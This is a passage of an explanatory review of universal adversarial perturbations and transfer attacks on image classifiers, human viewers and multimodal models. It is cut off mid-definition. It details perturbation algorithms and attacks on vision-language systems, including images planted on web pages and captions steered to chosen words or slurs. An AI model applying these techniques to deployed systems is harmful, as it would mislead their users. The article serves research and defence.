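# Population-level adversarial examples: inputs that affect many people or many models at once

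## Adversarial examples, and what changes when one must work on many receivers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a person or machine misjudges it. In the standard illustration, an image-recognition network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to see, it labels the photograph a gibbon with high confidence. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, researchers constructed such inputs for spam filters in 2004, and the field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks.

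Designing models that resist these attacks and stay accurate is still an open problem, according to Vassilev and colleagues. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an attack in which attackers altered a computer-generated picture of a woman to match the embedding of a generated picture of a man (an embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image). Given the original and the altered picture together, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 described two people of different genders.

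Most adversarial attacks target one picture and one model. A separate question is whether one input, or one change that can be applied to any input, can mislead many models or many people. The technical literature has no single name for this. Researchers mostly use the terms "universal perturbations" and "transfer", which are easy to confuse.

### One image, one model

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the thousand object names in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neural network receives a photograph as a list of numbers, x. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so x contains 196,608 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The network turns x into one score per label. The scores add up to 1, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating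 the Robustness of Neural Networks*). We write f for the receiver, the network or person that judges the input, and f(x) for its answer.

The perturbation v is a second list of the same length, holding the amount added to each value, and x + v is the altered image. With no limit on the changes, an attacker could replace the image with a picture of a gibbon, so researchers cap the size of v at a bound ξ. They commonly measure size with either the ℓ2 norm or the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. If a strip of four grey pixels changes from (100, 120, 80, 200) to (103, 116, 80, 200), then v = (3, −4, 0, 0), the ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the ℓ∞ norm is 4. Raising all four original pixels by 4 instead would keep the ℓ∞ norm at 4 but increase the ℓ2 norm to 8.

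In a full-sized image, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of the same change can differ greatly. If each of the 196,608 values shifts by 2, the ℓ∞ norm is 2 and the ℓ2 norm is about 887. A value of ξ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the brightness scale. Neither norm matches human vision well, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches it perfectly.

A per-instance attack computes v afresh for one input, usually against one model. The panda comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who attacked GoogLeNet, an image network of that time, with a single step:

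v = ξ · sign( ∇ₓ J(x, y) )

Here J is the training loss, which is lower the better the network's answer fits the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether J rises or falls as each pixel value increases. The attacker uses only the gradient's signs and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ξ in the direction that increases J. For the panda, ξ was 0.007 in the ℓ∞ norm, about the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store.

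Such a small step works because an image has so many pixels. If a model computes a weighted sum of 100,000 inputs, with weights of size 0.01, then changing each input by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by 1,000. Random noise of the same size would typically move the sum by only about 3, because it mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks behave enough like weighted sums to be vulnerable for the same reason.

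Their attack is untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one chosen wrong label. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks still succeeded on every image they tried, even against networks hardened with what was then a leading defence. Attacks almost always work when the attacker can see inside the model and run a new computation for each image.

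Mistakes must be defined carefully when the receivers include people. The glossary in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires an adversarial example to look like a valid input to a human observer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that adversarial examples for humans would be impossible if the definition required a departure from human judgement or an invisible change. The paper treats the label people give the unaltered image as correct, and keeps v small enough that a viewer with unlimited time would still give that label.

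In *Adversarial Gain*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) define a mistake more generally, as a departure from the answer of an oracle, or ideal judge. For many tasks the only available oracle is a person, and they cite a survey on altered text in which people also sometimes changed their answers. The rule of Elsayed and colleagues is the workable one for pictures, though it counts people as fooled only by comparison with how they answer after a longer look.

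### Many inputs, many models, many people

Fix the model and let the images vary. A universal perturbation is a single v that changes the model's answer on most images to which anyone adds it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions: the size of v must not exceed ξ, and

Pr[ f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn at random, with f and v fixed

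where δ is the share of images that the attacker can afford to miss. The probability on the left is the fooling rate. If 1,000 photographs receive the same v and 800 labels change, it is 80%. For CaffeNet, an early image network, the team built a perturbation from a sample of 10,000 images, adding up small corrections picture by picture. It changed the label of 93.3% of 50,000 other images, with ξ = 10 in the ℓ∞ norm, against an average image norm of about 250. The fooling rate counts changed labels, so a picture that the network had wrong before and has right afterwards also counts as fooled.

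A linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s shows what an attacker gives up by fixing v. Its gradient has the same signs for every 3, so a perturbation computed for one 3 works on all of them. But adding that v to a 7 only pushes the score further towards 7. The per-instance attack can reverse the signs for the 7s, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. No single fixed v could cause such a high error rate on both digits.

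Now hold the finished image still and let the model vary. Transfer is the success of an attack on a receiver that played no part in making it, and the probability runs over receivers:

Pr[ f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ], for f drawn at random from a population of models, with x and v fixed

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, use a closely related quantity, the expected loss of one fixed adversarial example over a distribution of models (a higher loss means a worse error). No attacker can compute it, since nobody has every possible model. So the attacker averages the loss over the N models at hand and hopes that they are typical. Yao and colleagues call the resulting shortfall the transferability error. It is the expected loss of the best possible example within the size bound minus that of the example actually found. They prove that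 it is at most twice the largest gap between the average loss over the N models and the average over the whole population.

An attack's transfer rate depends on the population it is measured on. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, expect more transfer between networks that process the same inputs in similar ways, and recommend testing a model with attacks made on both similar and dissimilar networks. A rate measured only between similar networks will overstate how well the attack works on a more varied population.

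With only v fixed, both the image and the model can vary:

Pr[ f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ], for x and f both drawn at random

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a perturbation that does well here "doubly universal". They tried each of their perturbations on six networks. If those six networks, weighted equally, represent the population of models, the perturbation made on VGG-19 scores 64% and the one made on GoogLeNet scores 49%. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) require a single v to also carry over to new datasets and new tasks, such as writing captions. They target CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text, and the larger systems built on it.

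People need a different yardstick. A person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second makes errors even when nobody has tampered with it, so one changed answer proves nothing. What an experimenter can estimate is a shift in the probability of choosing some answer A, the one that the perturbation favours:

shift = average over people of ( Pr[ choose A, given x + v ] − Pr[ choose A, given a control image ] )

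The control may be the same picture with the perturbation turned upside down, which keeps the amount of noise but breaks its alignment with the picture. In another design, viewers must choose between two options, arranged so that a viewer unaffected by the perturbation picks each one half the time, which sets the baseline at 50%. This measure also avoids the dispute about mistakes, because neither option has to be correct.

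*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives two figures on this common scale. When the images were changed by at most 2 brightness steps out of 255, people chose the favoured answer on 52% of trials, and a network not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%. These rates are 2 and about 35 percentage points above chance. According to the paper, an effect too weak to matter for any individual can still be reliable "at a population level", which in the formula means a positive average over many people. An average of 52% could come from everyone leaning slightly towards A, or from a few people leaning heavily and the rest not at all.

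### What an attacker needs, and what can be used again

Which of these attacks an attacker can use depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A black-box attacker lacks that access and has two options. One is to query the model repeatedly and adjust the image according to its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that the better recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The other is to attack a substitute model and rely on the attack transferring to the target. An attacker who wants to mislead people has to use a substitute model, because no one can measure the gradients of a human brain.

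| Attack | What the attacker must know | Work for each new target | Reusable? | How someone might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-instance, white-box | The model's parameters | A new computation for every image | No | Only by examining the image |
| Per-instance, by queries | The model's answers | Up to about 1,000 queries for every image | No | A run of odd queries |
| Finished input, transferred to other models | A substitute model | None for a new model, a new computation for a new image | Across models | The same image turns up repeatedly |
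| Universal perturbation | The model or a substitute, and sample images | One addition | Across images, partly across models | The same pattern recurs in different images |
| Finished image shown to people | Substitute models | None for a new viewer | Across viewers | Visible noise if ξ is large; if small, only averages over many choices |

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) rates universal perturbations a greater practical threat than perturbations made separately for each input, partly because they take less computation. Huang and colleagues stress that transfer also lets the attacker avoid sending the target a long series of suspicious queries. However, reused perturbations succeed less often. Carlini and Wagner produced a wrong label of their choosing 100% of the time, whereas the universal ℓ∞ perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed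 between 78% and 94% of labels on the networks they were made for, without aiming for a particular wrong label. The experiments used different networks and bounds, so these figures give only a rough idea of the gap.

Some methods fall between these types. *Dual-Flow* (2025) describes generative attacks, in which the attacker trains a second network, the generator, to produce a perturbation tailored to each image it receives. The attacker can reuse the generator on new images. These attacks often have higher success rates than a single fixed v.

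A perturbation that fools a dozen networks on one image may fail on the next image. Huang and colleagues note that perturbations tailored to one sample cannot be expected to work on others. A perturbation can also work across many images but transfer less well to other networks. One made on GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of GoogLeNet's own labels but 39.2% of VGG-16's.

Transfer from models to people is even less certain. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes images that several networks confidently labeled the same way, but people seldom agreed with the label. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports on images made to attack four robust networks, which are trained on adversarial examples so that small changes sway them less. Each targeted network agreed with people's choices at about chance level. Seventeen other robust networks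 that were not targeted matched individual viewers 67.3% of the time, while viewers matched one another 81.3% of the time. The images evidently misled the targeted networks far more than the others, and people still largely agreed with one another.

Experiments on models have tested whether one perturbation works on many inputs, whether a finished adversarial input transfers to other models, and whether one perturbation can do both. The experiments on people by Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues used finished images, each with its own perturbation, so they leave open whether one fixed perturbation could sway viewers whatever picture it is added to.

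## Building one perturbation that works on most images

A per-instance attack follows the gradient for a single image. A universal perturbation has to work on thousands of images whose gradients differ, so an attacker needs a way to combine them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built theirs in 2017 by chaining many per-instance attacks. Later teams found faster methods, and recent work has applied the idea to models that answer questions about pictures.

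### The 2017 algorithm

The algorithm relies on DeepFool, an attack that three of the four authors had published a year earlier and that computes a separate perturbation for each picture. DeepFool looks for the smallest change, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that moves a picture across the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all pictures where the classifier's label changes. It treats the network as linear near the picture, steps towards the boundary, and repeats from the new position until the label changes.

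To build a universal perturbation, the attacker collects a sample of images and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take an image x from the sample. If f(x + v) already differs from f(x), leave v alone and take the next image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra push Δv that makes f(x + v + Δv) differ from f(x).
4. Add Δv to v, then project the result back inside the bound ξ.
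5. After the last image, compute the fooling rate on the whole sample. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise go through the images again.

The projection in step 4 replaces an oversized perturbation with the nearest one that the bound allows. With the ℓ∞ norm, it clips every value to the range from −ξ to ξ. For example, if ξ = 10, adding a new push of (4, −2, −1, 3) to the current perturbation (8, −3, 10, 0) gives (12, −5, 9, 3), which the projection changes to (10, −5, 9, 3). With the ℓ2 norm, the projection shrinks all the values by the same factor.

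After the projection, v may no longer fool the network on the image the push was meant for. A push for one image can also undo the effect of v on an earlier one. The algorithm therefore usually needs several passes, and Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that it is not guaranteed to reach the desired fooling rate. It accepts any v within the bound that reaches that rate and does not look for the smallest one.

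Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on CaffeNet and five other networks, with ξ = 10 in the ℓ∞ norm and 10,000 training images, about ten for each label. On the ImageNet validation set, the fooling rates were 93.7% for VGG-F, 93.3% for CaffeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152, 78.9% for GoogLeNet, 78.3% for VGG-16 and 77.8% for VGG-19. The perturbations worked almost as well on these new images as on the 10,000 used to build them, where the rates were at most two points higher. With an ℓ2 bound of 2,000, against an average image norm of about 50,000, the rates ranged from 82.0% to 90.3%. The highest was for VGG-16, which had one of the lowest rates under the ℓ∞ bound.

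The size of the change does not explain these rates. On CaffeNet, random noise with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed 10% of labels, compared with about 85% for the universal perturbation. The team describes its perturbations as "quasi-imperceptible" and supports this with sample pictures, not a test on viewers.

The attack was untargeted, but GoogLeNet gave most classes of image one of a few dominant wrong labels. Of twelve sample pictures in the paper, the network labelled two as Indian elephants, two as African grey parrots and two as macaws.

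The algorithm also needs surprisingly few images. A perturbation built from 500 images, fewer than one per label, changed GoogLeNet's label for over 30% of validation images. It worked on many kinds of object that the sample didn't include. The team attributes this to the decision boundaries around different images sharing much of their geometry.

Changing the order of the images produces a different perturbation. The team compared five built for GoogLeNet by computing the normalised inner product of each pair, which is 1 for two perturbations that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. It never exceeded 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, so the five are nearly orthogonal. They are not entirely unrelated, because two random perturbations of an image with 196,608 values would typically have an inner product of around 0.002, and the team noticed a similar pattern in all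 five GoogLeNet perturbations. A defender who learns to recognise one universal perturbation may therefore not recognise another.

### Raising the average loss directly

Running DeepFool on one image after another is slow. Shafahi and colleagues dropped it and looked for the v that makes the network's average loss over N images as large as possible:

maximise (1/N) · Σ min( J(xᵢ + v, yᵢ), β ), with the size of v at most ξ

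The method resembles the single gradient step that produced the panda example, but it averages the gradient over a batch of images and repeats the step many times. After each step, it projects v back inside the bound. Each update is therefore computed from a whole batch, rather than from one image as with DeepFool.

The cap β stops any single image from dominating the average. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label, so it has no upper limit. For example, with 100 images, one perturbation might raise the loss on a single image to 500 and leave the others at 0.1, for an average of 5.1. Another might raise the loss on every image to 3, so that the network gives each correct label a probability of only 5%. Without a cap, the first perturbation scores higher, even though it fools the network on only one image. With β = 9, a value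 that worked well in the team's tests, its average falls to about 0.19, while the second perturbation's average stays at 3.

Shafahi and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 5,000 images, with ten passes each and ξ = 10, and measured accuracy instead of the fooling rate. GoogLeNet's accuracy on new images fell from 69.7% to 40.7% with the 2017 algorithm and to 19.8% with gradient ascent. VGG-16's fell from 70.9% to 36.0% with the 2017 algorithm and to 22.5% with gradient ascent. Gradient ascent was also faster than the 2017 algorithm, taking 482 seconds instead of 9,856 on GoogLeNet and 953 instead of 6,076 on VGG-16.

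The form of the step also affects how strong the perturbation is. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the team attacked a network that was 95.2% accurate. Steps that followed the raw gradient reduced its accuracy to 42.6%, while steps that used only the gradient's signs reduced it to 13.8%. The stronger perturbations had visible geometric patterns, including checkerboards.

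Even a good universal perturbation has to be larger than one made for a single image. Shafahi and colleagues note that changing each pixel value by up to 2 brightness steps is often enough for a single-image attack to seriously reduce accuracy on ImageNet, whereas work on universal perturbations commonly allows up to 10.

### Networks that generate perturbations

An attacker can also train a generator to produce universal perturbations. Three groups posted papers on this within four days of one another in December 2017. A universal generator takes only random noise as input, whereas generators that tailor a perturbation to each image need to receive that image.

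In the version by Hayes and Danezis (2017), *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, the generator turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation. The attacker scales it to fit the bound, adds it to a training image and passes the sum to the network under attack. The loss for training the generator is

max( log p(original label) − log p(most likely other label), 0 ) + α · size of v

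where p is the probability that the attacked network gives a label. The first term is positive as long as the original label is still ahead, and reaches zero when another label catches up. The second term favours small perturbations, with α setting its weight. The attacker computes how the loss depends on the generator's parameters and adjusts only those, leaving the attacked network as it is. After training, every fresh set of random numbers gives a new perturbation at almost no cost.

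Hayes and Danezis report mixed results, although they write that their method consistently outperformed the 2017 algorithm. Under the ℓ∞ bound, their generator caused more errors on all three ImageNet networks, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Under the ℓ2 bound, the 2017 algorithm did better on two of the three. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, fed their generator a fixed random pattern and also had mixed results. Under the ℓ2 bound, it fooled VGG-19 on 94.9% of images, compared with 84.5% for the 2017 algorithm, but fooled ResNet-152 on 79.5%, compared with 88.5%.

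A generator may learn to produce almost the same perturbation whatever noise it receives. *NAG* (2017) addresses this by also training the generator for diversity. According to *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023), the attacker separately adds two of the generator's perturbations to the same image, and the loss is lower when the attacked network's internal responses to the two results are further apart. *NAG* reports higher fooling rates than earlier attacks, but Hayes and Danezis could not obtain its code and failed to reproduce its results.

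Generators also made targeted universal perturbations practical. Hayes and Danezis picked "golf ball" at random as the target, and their perturbations made VGG-19 assign that label to 51% of images, Inception-v3 to 65% and ResNet-152 to 73%. For "broccoli" the rates were 48%, 60% and 69%. The golf-ball perturbations show a clear golf-ball texture when the contrast is increased. Poursaeed and colleagues also found patterns resembling the target in their perturbations. The network apparently responds to a faint picture of the target laid over the original image.

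### What the newer methods gained

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* and added their own, DM-UAP, which makes the task harder during training. Before each update of v, DM-UAP nudges the attacked network's parameters so that the network classifies the current batch of clean images more confidently. It then nudges the images to increase that confidence further, and finally changes v to raise the loss. The nudges start small and grow over 20 passes through the sample. A perturbation that can fool these more confident variants should more easily fool the original network on ordinary images.

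The fooling rates below are percentages of validation images, with ξ = 10 in the ℓ∞ norm. All rows but the first come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran each method with both 10,000 and 500 images.

| Method | Images used | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm, as first reported | 10,000 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| 2017 algorithm, rerun | 10,000 | 55.0 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
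| 2017 algorithm, rerun | 500 | 15.9 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 18.0 |
| Generator of Poursaeed and colleagues | 10,000 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 82.3 | 73.8 |
| Generator of Poursaeed and colleagues | 500 | 33.3 | 57.8 | 60.8 | 46.7 |
| Gradient ascent of Shafahi and colleagues | 10,000 | 86.1 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 90.3 |
| Gradient ascent of Shafahi and colleagues | 500 | 55.4 | 73.1 | 65.5 | 18.9 |
| DM-UAP | 10,000 | 93.3 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 92.9 |
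| DM-UAP | 500 | 88.1 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 83.9 |

DM-UAP beats plain gradient ascent by 3 to 7 percentage points with 10,000 images, and by 24 to 65 points with 500. The main benefit of the newer method is that an attacker needs far fewer images. It takes longer to run, 2 hours and 21 minutes instead of 28 minutes for VGG-16, but an attacker runs it only once per perturbation.

When rerun, the 2017 algorithm fell well short of its original figures on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. With 500 images, it fooled GoogLeNet on 15.9% of pictures, about half the rate Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported. The number of passes may explain part of the gap, since the original algorithm continues until it reaches its target. The early claim that 500 images are enough therefore looks doubtful for the 2017 algorithm, but it is well supported for DM-UAP.

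### Universal attacks on models that write text

A multimodal model takes pictures and text together and writes an answer. It doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, so a fooling rate no longer makes sense, and researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Some of the first attacks targeted the link between pictures and words. Many vision-language models learn this link through contrastive training, which gives a picture and its caption similar internal representations and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) uses a malicious version of this training to teach a generator to produce universal perturbations that break the match between a picture and its caption.

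*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that receive several images at once. In its scenario, an attacker posts altered images online or places them in advertisements. A model may later read a web page containing some of these images among many others, and the attacker cannot control how many images appear or in what order.

The team learned two fixed perturbations on one open model, Mantis-CLIP, using 17,000 training examples, and left the model's parameters unchanged. One part of the loss lowered the probability of the correct answer, and others pushed the model's internal activity away from normal. The most unusual part used attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each piece of its input (a token) when processing the others. It rewarded perturbations that drew attention from the tokens of clean images and text, so that two altered images could disrupt how the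 model processed the rest of the input. The team calls this effect "contagious". Another part weakened the link between an image and its number in the prompt, so that the attack would still work if the order changed.

The attack was untargeted, and the perturbations were meant to be invisible. No pixel value changed by more than 12 out of 255. On LPIPS, a computed measure of how different two images look (0 means identical), the altered images scored 0.021, compared with 0.068 for the best earlier attack.

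Across seven models and five sets of questions about multiple images, Ishmam and colleagues report an average success rate of 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the strongest earlier attack in each setting. Using two perturbations instead of one helped considerably, but adding more made little difference. The benefit of the contagious part is less certain, because removing it lowered the success rate by 3 percentage points in one comparison and 12 in another. Learning the perturbations took 48 hours of GPU time, but applying them to a new example takes half a second. A rival attack that optimises every image separately needs 600 seconds.

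The 75.8% success rate may overstate how many errors the perturbations caused. Any wrong answer counts as a success, so the figure may include mistakes the models would also have made on unaltered pictures. The result for Mantis-CLIP, the model used to make the perturbations, suggests this. Its success rate was 71.9%, no higher than that of any of the other six models, although an attack normally works best on the model used to make it. On NLVR2, a set of true-or-false questions about pairs of photographs, the average success rate was 59.7%, but guessing would give a wrong answer half the time. The 19.5-point lead over earlier attacks is better evidence, because every attack was tested on the same questions and models.

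*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes a targeted attack, meant to make a captioning model mention a word of the attacker's choice, whatever the picture shows. The model is BLIP, released by Salesforce researchers in 2022, which divides a picture into small square patches, 577 by the paper's count. The attack finds the patches that receive the most attention across a batch of images and changes only those, adjusting their pixels by gradient steps until BLIP is likely to write "a picture of a", followed by the chosen word. The altered patches have the same positions and contents in every image.

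Parekh built each attack from 20 photographs and tested it on 50 new ones from a different collection. For eleven harmless words, including "balloon", "pillow" and "colonel", the average success rate was 52% with three altered patches, 84% with five and 94% with seven, which cover about 1.2% of the picture. Insults and slurs worked about as well, with averages of 96% and 95%. With only 50 test images per word, differences of a few points between words mean little.

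These changes are visible because the method limits the number of patches but not how much each one changes. The result is a picture with a few squares of noise, which a viewer might take for a camera fault. A variant that scatters the changes over the picture looks more natural, but it must alter 20% to 35% of the pixels. The attacker also controls less of the caption than the paper's phrase "arbitrary target captions" implies. In one example, BLIP wrote "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", but only the bottle came from the attack. Parekh had full access to BLIP's parameters and tested no other model.

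Commercial models do not offer that access. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made targeted universal perturbations on open image encoders and then tried them on commercial systems. The attacker picks a target picture, such as a cat, and computes one perturbation that should make any image look like the target to the model. Earlier targeted attacks on such systems computed a new perturbation for each image, and these perturbations no longer worked when the team added them to different images.

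Running the earlier attacks on many images at once gave unstable results, because each step used a random source image and random crops of both that image and the target. Lu and colleagues averaged over several crops of the target, which reduces the random variation in the gradient in proportion to the number of crops. They also started from a perturbation already trained on many other targets, and 50 steps from there worked at least as well as 300 steps from scratch. On images not used in making the perturbation, their success rate beat that of the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Google's Gemini 2.0. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness steps, more than in LAMP or the 2017 experiments, and might show as a faint texture on a plain background. Both companies have since released several newer generations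 of models.

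## Why the same change works on so many images

A single perturbation can fool a network on most images only if the decision boundary lies in a similar direction from many of them. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two labels, which computes a score w · x, the weighted sum of the pixel values, and gives one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose w = (3, 4) and three two-pixel images have the values (1, 0.5), (2, 1) and (1, 3), with brightness measured from mid-grey. Their scores are 5, 10 and 15. An image's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of w, which is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the images lie at distances 1, 2 and 3.

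The shortest path from each of the three images to the boundary runs directly against w. A push of length 3.1 in that direction is v = (−1.86, −2.48). It lowers every score by 15.5, to −10.5, −5.5 and −0.5, so all three labels change. But an image that started on the other side with a score of −5 moves to −20.5, and its distance from the boundary grows from 1 to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) that if each label covers half of the images, one fixed v can fool only half of them.

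### Many labels, a few of them dominant

The universal perturbations of 2017 changed the predicted label on up to 94% of images. One reason is that ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels. If a perturbation raises the score of one label above all the others, it fools the network on every image except those that already had that label. If the labels were equally common, it would fail on only one image in a thousand.

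Real universal perturbations come fairly close to this, as GoogLeNet's few dominant wrong labels show. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for that network, with an arrow from one label to another whenever the perturbation moved most images of the first class to the second. The graph split into separate groups, and most arrows within a group led to a single dominant label. One group consisted largely of household objects, including pillows, refrigerators, televisions and wardrobes. The team suggests that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images, so a perturbation can move an image into one from almost anywhere. This remains a hypothesis, since the graph shows only which labels the images received, not how large the regions are.

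### Shared directions in the boundary

Having many labels would not help much if every image had to be changed in a different direction. In a space with d dimensions, a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to the direction of the nearest boundary, and only about 1/√d of its length points that way. It therefore has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the required length at roughly 20,000 in the ℓ2 norm for most ImageNet images. For an image with 196,608 values, √d is about 443, which implies a smallest adversarial perturbation of about 45. Their universal perturbations had a norm of at most 2,000, which is much longer than a perturbation made for one image but only a tenth of the length random noise would need.

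The team argues that if the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would be about as long as a random one. To look for common directions, they computed the smallest perturbation that fools CaffeNet on each image in the validation set. This perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces near that image. They scaled these vectors to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. For a two-label linear classifier, all the columns would be parallel and only one singular value would be above zero. Columns pointing in random directions would give singular values that decrease slowly. CaffeNet's decreased quickly, which suggests that most of its boundary directions lie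 close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

The team then picked a random vector of norm 2,000 from the space spanned by the 100 strongest directions and added it to images that had not been used to find those directions. The vector fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of these images, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector of the same norm.

The shared directions explain only part of the effect, however, because the full algorithm fooled the network on 85% of images at this length. It searches for a good direction within the subspace instead of taking one at random. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared its perturbation with others of equal length, including the sum of the separate perturbations of all the sample images, and none of these alternatives fooled the network on more than 45% of images.

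### Boundaries that curve around the image

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues soon concluded that the directions of the boundary were not enough to explain small universal perturbations. They prove that if the boundary is flat near each image, there is a v that fools the network on most images when the attacker may either add or subtract it. Its length grows with √m, where m is the number of dimensions that the boundary directions span. A linear classifier with 1,000 labels has m = 999, so v would be about 32 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, multiplied by a constant that depends on how many images the attacker is willing to miss. In deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of labels, so the guaranteed length is too large to explain the small universal perturbations that exist.

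Researchers have looked to the curvature of the network's decision boundaries for an explanation. Suppose the nearest boundary is 1 unit above an image. If the boundary is flat, a sideways step never reaches it. Now suppose it curves around the image as part of a circle of radius 13, centred 12 units below the image. A sideways step of 5 units then reaches it, because 12² + 5² = 13². The step works equally well to the left or to the right. If the boundary curves this way around most images along the same sideways direction, one perturbation can fool the network on all of them, even if the directions to their nearest boundaries differ.

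The team proves that small universal perturbations exist whenever the boundary curves around most images along a shared set of m directions. If the distance to the boundary is 1, the required length is roughly

1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

where κ measures the curvature. The more strongly the boundary curves, the smaller the perturbation can be.

The proof also implies that a random vector from these directions should work without any search. The team tested this on LeNet, a small early network, by finding the directions of highest average curvature near 100 CIFAR-10 images. Random vectors from this subspace fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of new images, although they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. The 2017 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to do about as well. Random vectors from the subspace of boundary directions, which ignores curvature, fooled the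 same network less often. This is good evidence for the curvature explanation over the flat model, at least in a small network. CaffeNet's boundary also curved strongly along a perturbation from the 2017 algorithm, which doesn't use curvature, but was almost flat along random directions.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, investigated what networks use the curved directions for. They computed them separately for each label. In one CIFAR-10 network, a direction for "frog" looked like faint diamond-shaped stripes, and adding it to a picture of a deer changed the label to "frog". The same happened with other pictures. When the team plotted the frog score against the strength of the stripes, the curve had almost the same shape for every picture and only moved up or down. The score is therefore approximately a sum of two parts:

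score(x) ≈ G(amount of the pattern in x) + H(everything else in x)

Adding the pattern changes G in much the same way whatever H is, so the same perturbation works on many pictures. A linear classifier has this form too, but its G is a straight line, so subtracting the pattern has the opposite effect to adding it. In Jetley and colleagues' networks, G was often roughly symmetrical, and adding or subtracting enough of the pattern could raise the frog score.

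The networks also relied on these directions to classify ordinary images. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the part of each image that lay along the most curved directions, a fairly small number of directions was often enough to preserve most of the original accuracy. The flattest directions were far less useful. Removing image detail made AlexNet, another early network, harder to attack but less accurate. Shrinking images to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again reduced the success rate of DeepFool's per-instance perturbations from 100% to about 42%, but accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. Making the perturbations ten times larger raised their success rate to 88%, and they were still tiny compared with the images.

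### Patterns that predict the label but mean little to people

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) divides explanations of universal perturbations into geometric and feature-based ones. Jetley and colleagues' results fit both, because the curved directions are also patterns that the network uses to tell classes apart. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues give the best-known feature-based explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that small perturbations work because networks learn patterns that do predict the label, even though people can't see or make sense of them.

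In their definition, a feature g is any function that turns an image into a number. With two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the size bound:

useful: E[ y · g(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

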